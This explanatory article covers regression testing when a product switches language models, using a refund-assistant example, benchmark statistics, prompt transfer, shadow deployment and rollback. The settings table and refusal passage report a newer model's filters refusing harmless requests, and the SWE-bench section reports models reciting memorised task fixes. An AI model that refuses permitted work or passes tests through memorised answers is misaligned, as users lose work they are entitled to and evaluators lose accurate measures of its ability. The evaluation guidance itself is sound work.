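Eighteen turns can show that a model can't do the job, but they are too few to measure a small loss in quality. A model that refuses to compare routes or forgets the route in a follow-up question will probably do so every time, so one case is enough to expose it. But each turn changes the pass rate by 5.6 percentage points, and a model that gets one turn in ten wrong has a 15% chance of passing all 18. Even with no gains elsewhere, a candidate would have to fail at least six turns that the current model passed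 before the difference became statistically significant. The suite has even fewer tests of conversation. If the three-turn example is one of the 16 scenarios, the other 15 must have one turn each, so only one conversation tests the chatbot's memory.

CommunityOne's *Why We Switched to Gemma 4* describes a similar change in a chatbot that serves thousands of Discord communities. Gemma 4 31B passed 100% of the company's internal suite, compared with about 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At these pass rates, a four-point difference would be statistically significant only with about 150 cases or more. The result is still good evidence that the new model was not much worse, provided that the cases resemble what users ask.

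### At least one success, or success every time

Agents take many steps, and a different choice at an early step can change everything after it. Developers therefore often run each task several times. They can then summarise the results in two very different ways. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, and the tries are independent, then over k tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

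chance of success on every try = pᵏ

Researchers usually call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k, and the chance that all k tries succeed pass^k. For a model that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, and pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Success rate on one try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
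| 95% | 99.99997% | 77% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95% |

If the current model succeeds at a task 90% of the time and the candidate succeeds 80% of the time, the first measure shows almost no regression, while the second shows a drop of 26 points.

The first measure is appropriate when somebody can recognise a good result and discard the others, as when a programmer asks for five versions of a function and keeps one that passes its tests. A customer of the refund shop gets only one try, and a second attempt can't undo a wrong payment. For the shop, the plain success rate is the best estimate of how many customers get the right result. The all-five measure helps to find tasks on which the model is unreliable.

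Two models with the same average success rate over a suite can differ greatly in consistency. If every message has a 90% chance of a good reply, 59% of messages would get five good replies out of five. In the earlier mix of steady and unsteady messages, the average is also 90%, but about 85% of messages would.

Models can also differ in accuracy but be almost equally consistent. Princeton HAL's *Provider*, a table of results for Google's models, lists the two measures separately. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents that use tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8% for accuracy and 0.74 for consistency, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.0% and 0.75.

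### A suite that requires five successes

Gemini Scribe, an AI plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian, has a test suite that counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds on every try. Gemini Scribe's *Eval Suite* describes 54 tasks in four levels of difficulty, and the published results use five tries for each. Because the plugin can edit and delete a user's notes, the tests check the files on disk after each run, including whether notes the model should have left alone are unchanged. A task can also set a maximum number of tool calls, to catch a model that reads every note when one search would do.

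| Model (May 2026) | Completed all five runs | Solved the task in all five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 74.1% (40 of 54) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 57.4% (31 of 54) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 90.7% | 14.8% (8 of 54) |

The first column of results shows only whether the runs finished on time and without a technical error. Gemma finished nearly all its runs but solved few of the tasks, so a test that checked only for crashes would have missed most of its failures.

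The all-five score still varies by chance, although Gemini Scribe describes it as free of noise because one lucky run can't raise it. A task with a steady 90% success rate has a 59% chance of counting as solved, so two sets of five runs would give different results 48% of the time. The suite labels a task flaky if it succeeds on some tries but not all, and treats a formerly stable task that becomes flaky as a warning. That warning will often be false for a task like this one, which has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs.

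The plugin's developers approve a set of results by hand before saving it as a baseline. Each baseline is tied to an exact model name, never an alias such as "latest". Later runs of the same model are automatically compared with its baseline. This comparison detects changes in the plugin, but a new model has no baseline, so anyone considering a switch has to compare the two models' results directly.

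They applied the same rule to the judge. On 90 answers that people had labelled, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels 95.6% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 94.4%, a difference of one verdict. They chose Flash because Google might change the preview model without notice.

### A suite that can retry its failures

Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, uses promptfoo to test the prompts and extensions it provides for coding agents. Its test script makes a clean copy of the browser's code for the agent to work on and warns about unsaved changes that could affect the result. The script uses a fixed version of promptfoo so the team can check a new release before adopting it. Testers can also fix the version of Gemini CLI, the agent under test, which helps them distinguish the effects of a change in the agent from those of a change in the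 prompts or the browser's code.

The script can rerun failed tests, though retries are off by default. A test that passes on any attempt no longer counts as failed, so with four retries it needs only one success in five attempts. This is a sensible way to deal with network faults but a poor way to find regressions, because a task whose success rate had dropped from 99% to 70% would still pass 99.8% of the time.

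Another setting repeats every test, whether or not it passed the first time. With four repeats and no retries, the run succeeds only if all five attempts pass. The same task would then pass 95% of the time before the drop and 17% after it.

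## Comparing two models fairly and deciding whether to switch

Many developers switch models by changing little more than the model name in the code. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined about 5,100 public code changes that appeared to move away from models with announced retirement dates. Only 8% changed a prompt, and 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. More developers may have run tests without mentioning them.

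Testing a plain swap shows whether the candidate works with today's prompt, but not how well it could work with a prompt written for it. The refund assistant's template contains months of small corrections for the current model's behavior and none for A's or B's.

### How much the prompt matters

The best prompt for one model can make another perform worse than it would with a prompt of its own. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of short programming problems. o3 solved 92.27% with the best prompt they had found for GPT-4o and 98.37% with the best they had found for o3. They were presenting a tool that converts prompts between models, and the gap depends on how hard they searched for each model's best prompt.

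Tuning the prompt can also change which model scores higher. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) started eight models on the same one-sentence instruction and used six automatic methods to improve it. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from 26.3% of chess puzzles solved to 33.9%, overtaking GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2, which had both started near 32%. Its final lead over Muse Spark was about one percentage point, so their order is uncertain. But four of the six methods raised Flash Lite's score by at least six points, while none raised Luna's average.

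Flash Lite's best prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. Across all 49 transfers between models, 31 helped and 16 hurt, though the starting instruction was so bare that almost any sensible advice might have improved on it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on a language-reasoning task and found that a prompt tuned for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4% on average.

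Tuning a prompt for the new model sometimes doesn't improve results. When Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku, Casey and colleagues rewrote the old prompt for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite separately by hand, with Amazon's prompt optimiser, and with an automatic search. None of the new versions was clearly better than the old prompt on both test sets, and the version from Amazon's optimiser probably lowered correctness on one of them by about three points.

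*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* suggests checking a prompt's format instructions first, because they needed adapting between models while instructions about meaning carried over reliably. Verint had the same problem with Qwen3-32B, which often broke the required XML format until the team added examples of correct output to the prompt.

### A comparison in two stages

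A fair comparison therefore has two stages. First, the developers change only the model, which shows what customers would get from a plain swap. Then they tune the prompt template for the candidate model on one part of the test suite and measure the result on a held-out part.

OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* recommends a similar order. Developers first run the new model with the old prompt and reasoning level, then try one reasoning level lower, and then make the smallest prompt change that fixes a measured failure. The guide warns that a giant rewrite makes it impossible to find the source of a regression. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI instead advised GPT-5.5 developers to start again from the smallest prompt that did the job, because old prompts often prescribe too many steps. The shop can try small edits first and write a new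 template only if they fail.

Gains on the cases used to tune a prompt are likely to shrink on new ones. In one run of *Regimes* (2026), an automatic system for improving prompts, the gain was 0.18 on the tuning cases and 0.04 on held-out cases. In another run, two rules written for particular types of question caused new failures on the held-out cases. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) points out that repairs can also break other cases while accuracy barely changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the full suite before releasing any prompt change.

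For a fair held-out set, the refund shop's developers need new cases that they haven't used to tune either template. Splitting the existing 200 cases wouldn't work, because they tuned the current template on all of them.

In promptfoo, the developers can name each template and assign it to a model. This file runs A twice, once for each stage:

```yaml
prompts:
  templates/current.txt: current-template
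  templates/luna.txt: luna-template

providers:
  - id: openai:gpt-6-sol
    label: current
    prompts: [current-template]
  - id: openai:gpt-6-luna
    label: A-same-template
    prompts: [current-template]
  - id: openai:gpt-6-luna
    label: A-own-template
    prompts: [luna-template]
```

A fourth entry could run the current model on A's template. If the current model improves too, the shop can get some of the benefit without switching.

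### Settings that do not match

Even with the same template, two models may not run under equivalent settings. Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, is the hardest to match. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, "high" on that model doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as "high" on Sonnet 5. Some older Claude models used a token budget instead, and no fixed rule converts a budget into an effort level.

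Default reasoning levels also differ. Anthropic lists "high" as the default for Claude Opus 5 and "medium" for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.4 commonly ran without reasoning unless the developer requested it, but GPT-5.6 defaults to medium, so an application that never set the level could become slower and more expensive after the switch. Developers can run each model at two or three levels on the tuning cases, choose each model's best level that is fast enough, and compare the models at those levels.

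Other mismatches can look like a loss of quality:

| Setting | Mismatch | Possible effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the limit covers thinking as well as the reply | Replies stop in mid-sentence |
| Prefill (opening words that the developer supplies for the reply) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it, but Sonnet 5.5 rejects it | Every call ends in an error |
| Forced tool call | Sonnet 5 accepts it, but Sonnet 5.5 rejects it | Calls end in errors or, after a fix, the model sometimes skips the tool |
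| Tool format | In OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, GPT-6 Sol and Luna can call tools only with reasoning off | Calls fail, or the test runs without reasoning |
| Safety filters | Sonnet 5.5 declines requests in more categories than Sonnet 5 | The model refuses some harmless requests |

Suppose an application allows 400 tokens for a reply that takes 300 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same text would take about 390 on Sonnet 5.5, which leaves about 10 tokens for thinking. Sonnet 5.5 would fail many cases until the developers raised the limit.

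Developers have to fix any settings the new model rejects, such as temperature, before they can judge it. Kim found that 7.5% of the code changes mentioned changes to parameters. Forced tool calls need more care. If the shop's software now forces the model to call `find_order` first, developers switching to Sonnet 5.5 would have to replace that guarantee with an instruction in the prompt and add test cases that check whether the model calls the tool first.

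Refusals should be counted separately. Anthropic offers an automatic fallback that sends some refused requests to Sonnet 5, so a test suite that uses it could record Sonnet 5's answers as Sonnet 5.5's. An old instruction such as "write out all your reasoning" might trigger a refusal, because one refusal category covers requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its reply. OpenAI warns that the safety filters on GPT-5.6 can pause a reply for several seconds, long enough to exceed a strict response-time limit.

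The suite may miss some faults. A response from Sonnet 5.5 can begin with a block of thinking, which breaks software that treats the first block as the reply. Promptfoo parses responses with its own code, so every case could pass while the shop's application fails. A few tests should go through the application itself.

### Cost and delay per completed task

The price per token is a poor guide to what a task will cost. In Lesort and colleagues' tests, Muse Spark cost just $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, but it wrote about 8,200 tokens per chess move, while Flash Lite wrote 14. Muse Spark therefore cost ten times as much per move as Flash Lite and took 86 seconds instead of 0.7. Conversely, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra costs less per task than earlier models in several evaluations, despite its higher token price, because it writes fewer tokens.

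A cheap model can also be too slow. Bennett (2026), in *Is the cheap model good enough?*, compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Qwen3.8 Flash on programming problems. Qwen worked in a loop that planned the task, tried a solution and revised it. The two had similar pass rates, and Qwen was two cents cheaper per solved problem, but it took a median of 37 minutes, compared with 21 seconds for Opus.

Verint dropped Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was too slow, even though it answered more questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku. Sonnet's median response time on the company's internal test was 1.89 seconds, compared with 1.06 seconds for Haiku. Verint's service helps staff during conversations with customers, where even short delays matter.

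For the refund assistant, failures cost far more than tokens:

cost per good reply = (model bill + failures × cost of each failure) ÷ good replies

Suppose the suite's pass rates held for 100,000 messages a month and each failure needed a staff reply costing $3. The current model would cost ($600 for the model + $30,000 for staff replies) ÷ 90,000 good replies, or about 34 cents per good reply. A would cost about 26 cents, and B would cost about 53 cents even if it were free to use. Real costs are probably lower for all three because the suite contains extra difficult cases, but the model bill would still be a small part of them.

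### A written rule

The developers should write down what would make them switch before they see any results. Candidate A passes if the limit on acceptable loss is three points and fails if it is two, so a team that set the limit after seeing the results could get whichever answer it wanted.

The shop's rule has three parts:

1. The candidate must not fail any of the ten critical cases.
2. The 95% confidence interval must rule out a net loss of more than three percentage points.
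3. Two members of staff must read every negative flip. The shop won't switch while any flip remains in which the assistant offers money against the policy.

The staff should check the positive flips by the same standard. If they looked for grading mistakes only among A's losses, every correction would help A.

| Requirement | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| No critical failures | Met | Met |
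| No net loss above three points | Met | Not met: the interval runs from −9.1 to −0.9 |
| No remaining flips that offer money against the policy | Not yet met: eight of ten flips do this | Not needed for the decision |

B fails with today's template, but it could still improve with its own. Suppose the developers spend a week on a template for B and write 100 new cases:

| Model and template | 200 tuning cases | 100 new cases |
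|---|---|---|
| Current model, current template | 180 | 88 |
| B, current template | 170 | 84 |
| B, own template | 183 | 87 |

B now leads by three on the tuning cases but trails by one on the new cases, with five losses and four gains. It is no longer clearly worse, but its interval runs from a loss of about seven points to a gain of five, so it still fails the rule. Even if B were exactly as good as the current model, the shop would need about 780 new cases to have a good chance of showing that B meets the limit. Unless B offers something that A doesn't, the shop should stop testing it.

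Verint used a stricter rule, keeping a candidate only if the interval showed that the candidate was more often correct than Claude 3 Haiku. Candidate A would fail that test because its interval includes losses. Verint could use the stricter rule because it was replacing an old model and several newer ones were clearly better.

The shop's three-point limit is loose by comparison. A true loss of that size would cost $9,000 a month in staff replies, far more than A saves in model fees. If A passes the rule, the shop should therefore try it on live traffic before switching.

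### What to do about A's ten losses

Suppose the staff read A's ten negative flips and find three kinds of mistake. In six cases about damaged goods, A promises a refund without asking for a photograph. In two others, the customer returns one item from a larger order, and A refunds the whole order. In the last two, A passes an unclear message to staff when it could have answered.

The photograph problem probably comes from the template, which states the 30-day refund rule first and then says, "If goods arrive damaged, ask for a photograph." The developers can add "before promising a refund" to the end of that instruction and rerun all 200 cases. Suppose the six cases now pass, but A starts asking one customer who received the wrong item for a photograph. That regression is much milder, and the developers can accept it or adjust the wording again. They also need to try the new template on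 new damaged-goods messages.

For the partial refunds, the shop can send messages about larger orders to the current model. Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably predicts which answers an update will break, but the shop doesn't need one here because its software can check how many items are in an order before it calls a model. If messages about larger orders were 10% of the total, the monthly bill would be about $87 instead of $30. Verint also chose two models, Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files and Qwen3-32B for most others. With this setup, the shop would have to maintain and test two models, and would need another solution when the current one is retired.

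The shop can accept the two unnecessary handovers, because A's 14 gains save far more staff replies than these add.

If the fix for photographs doesn't work, the shop can wait to switch, because it has no retirement notice for its current model and a better candidate may appear within a few months. A team with a retirement date has less choice. It may have to switch to the best candidate it has and let staff check the kinds of cases that model handles poorly.

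### Trying the candidate on live traffic

After running the suite, the shop can run A on real messages without showing its replies to customers, which is called a shadow deployment. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends this for high-risk uses because the team can measure accuracy and safety before anybody acts on the output.

A shadow run includes requests that nobody thought to put in the suite, and it provides far more requests overall. If 12% of results flip between pass and fail, the shop would need about 9,400 messages, or three days of traffic, for an 80% chance of detecting a net loss of one percentage point. But the replies still need grading, and a model judge's errors would make the loss harder to detect.

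The shadow copy must use a mock `issue_refund` tool, or customers could receive two refunds. The shadow copy also works best on the first message of a conversation, because customers write their later messages in response to the current model.

Next, the shop can use A for a small share of customers. Zhou recommends limited releases with stopping criteria that the team sets beforehand, such as a limit on the error rate. The shop might start with 5% of customers and stop if A passes too many messages to staff or pays out unusually large refunds. The shop should compare those customers with the other 95% during the same week, because complaints and refunds vary with the season, and keep each customer on one model so that a conversation doesn't change models halfway through.

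A week at 5% covers about 1,170 messages. If the current model passes 10% of messages to staff, that sample is enough to detect a rise to about 12.5%. The first week can reveal a serious fault but not a small loss of quality, so the shop needs to keep measuring as it raises A's share.

### The way back

If A does badly, the shop needs to return to the old model quickly. The developers should store the old model's name, template and settings together, and restore them all at once. If they restored only the name, the old model would run on A's template, a combination they may never have tested.

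Many applications can't switch back this easily. In Kim's study, 94% of the changes away from retired models involved editing source code, usually because developers had written the model's name directly into it. Keeping the name in a configuration file would let the shop switch back without releasing new code.

A team can roll back to the old model only until the provider retires it. If a team with 60 days' notice spends six weeks on testing, it has 18 days left for a gradual release. Once the old model is retired, the team needs a second candidate that has passed the same rule with its own prompt template, in case the first one fails.

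Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, when teams could no longer run the old model beside the new one. Some teams didn't notice the shutdown at first because their software hid the error. For example, one application for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

The shop can also check how long a candidate is likely to remain available. Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model. That date passed on 15 October 2026 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it is 7 October 2027 for Haiku 5.5. A team that chose Haiku 4.5 now might have to repeat the process within months.

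### Rerunning a frozen suite in regulated software

In healthcare and other regulated fields, a company may have to show how it approved each change. Zhou proposes a frozen regression suite, a small set of important cases that stays the same between versions. The suite would run automatically whenever the team changes the model, its provider, the prompt templates, the system that selects documents for the model, or a large part of the document collection.

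Document changes are easy to overlook. Zhou's example is an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software from its manuals. A new manual could lead the assistant to mix old and new procedures even though the model and prompt are the same. A new returns policy could cause the same problem for the refund shop. If the policy were in a separate file, an automated check that runs only when somebody edits the prompt would miss the change.

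The suite checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private data and unequal treatment of different groups, but allows the wording to vary. Zhou also wants companies to decide in advance which results block a release or require further review, and to assign responsibility for designing, running and reviewing the tests. An auditor can then see from the records why the company accepted or reversed a change.

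Zhou based the proposal on earlier research and experience with one product, and gives no measurements of how many faults it catches. A frozen suite also becomes less useful as developers tune their prompts to its cases and customers start asking about other things. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends adding new examples periodically for this reason. A company can do both by comparing versions on the frozen cases and reporting results on newer cases separately.

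## What a private suite shows that a published benchmark does not, and the reverse

A published benchmark is a test with fixed tasks and scoring that anyone can use to compare models. The shop's private suite of 200 cases tests one application, and few people outside the shop will see it. The table compares the two as ways to choose a model for refunds.

| Criterion | The shop's private suite | A published benchmark |
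|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the task | Messages, policy and template from the shop itself | At best a similar job |
| Number and quality of cases | 200, checked by a few staff | Often hundreds or thousands, of uneven quality |
| Leakage into training data | Unlikely, though providers receive the prompts | Likely if the tasks and answers are public |
| Outside scrutiny | None, unless the shop invites it | Anyone can inspect public tasks and report faults |
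| Comparability between organisations | None | Good if everyone uses the same setup |
| Cost | Days of staff time to write, a few dollars to run | Free to look up, often expensive to build or run |
| Upkeep | The shop's own job, for instance when its policy changes | Up to the maintainers, who may stop |

The usual argument for a private suite is that a model's rank on published benchmarks may not carry over to an application's specific task, and that private test cases are less likely to have leaked into the model's training data.

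### How particular is the task?

Published benchmarks rarely test a whole job. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query to answer someone's question. Others used exam questions, mock websites or invented exercises. No public benchmark includes the shop's rule about photographs of damaged goods.

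The skills needed for a good refund reply are much less specific to the shop. The assistant has to read a date, work out whether 30 days have passed, follow instructions and write clearly, and public benchmarks test all of these. Some, such as τ-bench, include customer service tasks, which are even closer to the shop's own. The shop's policy, template and customers are unique to it, but it would take evidence to show how much they affect the ranking of models.

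### Where benchmark scores predict well

The best evidence that scores carry over comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible combinations had a score, so they looked for a way to predict the rest. Their method describes each model with two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark with two more, v₁ and v₂:

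predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets account for strong models and easy benchmarks. The last two terms account for a model being unusually good or bad at the kind of work a benchmark contains. For percentage scores, the method uses a stretched scale to keep predictions between 0 and 100.

For 27 newly released models, scores on just five benchmarks predicted the models' other benchmark scores with a median error of 4.8 points. In another test, the researchers hid half of each model's scores and filled the gaps with predictions. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly with a median accuracy of 92.1% across benchmarks.

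A team that wants a good general model can therefore learn a lot from a few public scores, but the shop needs finer distinctions. A is two points ahead of the current model and B is five points behind, so both gaps are about the size of a typical prediction error or smaller. The median accuracy in ordering pairs was 88.0% for those at least two points apart and 83.8% for all untied pairs. Comparing medians gives only a rough answer, but these figures suggest that pairs less than two points apart were ordered correctly about half the time.

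The method also can't predict results on a new private task from public scores alone. It needs several models' scores on a benchmark to find that benchmark's v₁ and v₂. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. The shop would have to write its suite and run it on several models before predicting another model's score.

### Where they predict poorly

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether well-known benchmarks of common sense predict performance on eight other tasks that require it. They ran 23 open-weight models on both. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a benchmark and a task, compared with about 7.7 places if the models were shuffled at random, so for many pairs of benchmark and task the benchmark gave little guidance. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically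 had only about one model in common.

The average hides large differences between tasks. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, ranked the models much as a test about people's false beliefs did, with a correlation of 0.88. But for a test of what speakers imply without saying, several correlations were negative. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since the eight tasks had between 31 and about 200 examples each. The tasks were also academic tests, and the models were older, with at most 72 billion parameters.

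*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, a 2025 study closer to the shop's problem, compared models' results on routine office tasks with their positions in an index that combines many public benchmarks. The best and worst models were the same in both, but Llama 3.1 70B ranked near the bottom of the index and near the top on the office tasks. A company that shortlisted models using the index would probably have left out one of its best candidates.

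Two other comparisons offer weaker evidence for the same point. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings on public data sets did not carry over to company data, but it tested models that make predictions from tables, not models that write replies. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, but those two tests measure such different things that close agreement would have been surprising.

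The size of the gap between the models helps reconcile the favourable and unfavourable findings. Almost any reasonable test can separate a very strong model from a very weak one, as the index did. But a team replacing a model usually chooses between a few good ones, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the gap between the top models shrank during 2025. When models are this close, the details of the task can easily decide which ranks higher, as they did in Toloka's comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

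Even a perfect prediction of A's pass rate would not have revealed its six losses on damaged goods.

### Leaked tasks

Strong evidence supports the claim about leakage, at least for benchmarks built from public material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this set of 500 real software faults. The faults and their fixes come from open-source projects, which many providers use as training data.

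OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. In the worst cases, a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini recited the task's description and the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI gives examples rather than a count, so it is unclear how much the leaks raised each model's score.

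The shop's messages aren't on the public web, so they can't leak this way unless a developer puts the suite in a public repository. Questions copied from published guides or benchmarks wouldn't have this protection.

Each run of a private suite still sends the prompts to a provider, which may keep them for a time, depending on the contract. The judge model's provider may receive the messages, replies and rubrics together, which are almost a set of questions with an answer key. Checks written in code stay on the shop's own computers. A team that worries about this can use code checks wherever they work, and choose a judge model from a company whose models it doesn't intend to test.

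### Faulty tasks

OpenAI complained about faulty tasks as well as leakage. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one task, a correct fix failed unless the model named a new function `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

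That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which would have left little room to improve. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points compared with the six-month rise of 6 points. In at least one of those tasks, its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes.

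These faults remained even though three experts had independently reviewed each of the 1,699 original problems before OpenAI chose the 500. Outsiders can read the tasks, which allowed the tasks to leak but also allowed the later audit to find the mistakes. The shop's private suite avoids such leaks but doesn't get that outside review.

### What a score is supposed to measure

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a "reasoning" benchmark has construct validity if models that score well on it also reason well. A test can lack construct validity even if its tasks have no errors.

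*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on several mathematics benchmarks correlate as strongly with scores on a spelling test as they do with one another, the benchmarks may only be measuring how good a model is in general.

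Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly all the articles they reviewed:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
- 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The reviewers often had to use their judgement, and two people coding the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The review also covers research only up to 2024. One of its examples shows how a convenient source of questions can mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore won't show how the model copes with awkward numbers.

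Repairing a benchmark doesn't necessarily make it more useful for choosing a model. Gevers and Daelemans also tested cleaned-up or reworded versions of the four benchmarks, and none was consistently better at predicting results on other tasks.

The refund suite's task is easier because it only has to measure whether replies follow the shop's policy. But it has the same problem if the developers add a criterion such as "is helpful" without saying what a helpful reply contains.

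### Different setups, different scores

A benchmark score depends on the software, prompt and settings used in the test as well as on the model. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. The 100% shows what Astra can do with software built around it, but the 70.3% is fairer for comparing it with other models that used the standard setup.

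Rankings can change too. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared ten models on cybersecurity tests. Two of the benchmarks test how well models score software vulnerabilities, but they use different conventions, and their rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put about 16 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Some models moved by as many as five places.

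Published scores aren't automatically comparable between organisations. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that their collection mixes scores obtained with different prompts, reasoning levels and testing software, and that changing the software alone can move a score by more than five points. The private suite has an advantage here because the shop tests every model through its own template and can choose the settings its customers will get.

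### When every model scores near the top

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. Stanford HAI reports that models are improving faster than the tests researchers build to measure them. New tests can take a lot of expert work. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, experts reviewed one another's questions and tried to answer questions from outside their own fields to confirm that they were hard.

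A speaker in a discussion published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that people learn something useful about what a model can do even if it scores 100% on a test the day the test comes out, so saturation is not a failure.

This is right about a single model's ability but doesn't help choose between two models that both score 100%. In a regression suite, though, near-perfect scores are desirable, as Anthropic's advice to aim for almost 100% implies.

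### The limits of private suites

Most faults in published benchmarks can also occur in private ones, where fewer people are likely to notice them. With 200 cases, the shop can't reliably detect a small loss in quality. Bean and colleagues criticise benchmark authors for using whatever data was easy to get, and a developer who takes test messages from last week's log does the same thing.

The suite also reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it. If the developer who wrote the late-request cases believed that the 30 days start on the order date, but the shop's published terms say they start on delivery, every expected answer near the limit would be wrong. The results would look normal, even though a model that followed the published terms would fail those cases and one that shared the developer's mistake would pass.

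Reviewing only the failed cases can reveal checks that are too strict, but it misses checks that accept bad replies. OpenAI's audit had the same limit, since it examined tasks that a model often failed. Somebody who didn't write the cases should therefore read a sample of the passes too.

A private suite also can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test, as Anthropic found after it shortened Claude Code's answers. If a candidate model starts offering customers a discount code it has invented, and no check looks for invented offers, every one of those replies could pass. Public benchmarks have gaps too, but they were written by different people with different assumptions, so some of the gaps will be in different places.

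The results are also weak evidence for anyone outside the team. If the shop announced that A had passed 92% of its tests, another company couldn't tell whether the cases were hard, the checks were sound, or the shop had tried ten suites and reported only the best score. It also couldn't compare the 92% with its own assistant's score. To convince a customer or a regulator, the shop would have to show its cases and records to an independent reviewer.

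After a switch, the shop's staff can check the suite by grading a random sample of live replies and comparing the share of good ones with the suite's pass rate, weighted to match real traffic. If the suite predicted 92% but only 85% of 500 live replies are good, the suite is missing something that customers ask about. Few published benchmarks can be compared so directly with the work they are meant to represent.

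### Why a pass is not evidence of general ability or safety

A program that stored 200 good replies and returned the right one for each test message would pass the whole suite but couldn't answer a 201st message. Real models can handle messages they haven't seen, but the suite is evidence of this only for messages like those in it. It doesn't show whether A can translate a contract or write a program. If the shop later wants the assistant to recommend products, it will need new test cases.

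The same limit applies to safety. The ten critical cases test only whether the model discloses another customer's details, and passing them all is weak evidence that it won't. A model could pass every refund case and still give dangerous medical advice or help somebody write malware, because no case tests for either. Testing for such behaviour takes specialists and sometimes requires access to the model that the provider's ordinary customers don't have. The shop therefore has to rely on what the provider and outside evaluators publish, and a good refund score shouldn't make it less cautious if those reports show safety problems.

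### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Private suites and published benchmarks both depend on somebody's choice of tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers also compare their models with a measure that needs no tasks at all. Perplexity, in this use, shows how well a model predicts the next token in text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

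Here p is the probability that the model gave the token that actually came next. If p were always 1/8, the perplexity would be 8. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements on 22 November and suggested that developers use perplexity to inform shared safety standards. So the proposal is about tracking AI progress, not choosing a model for a product.

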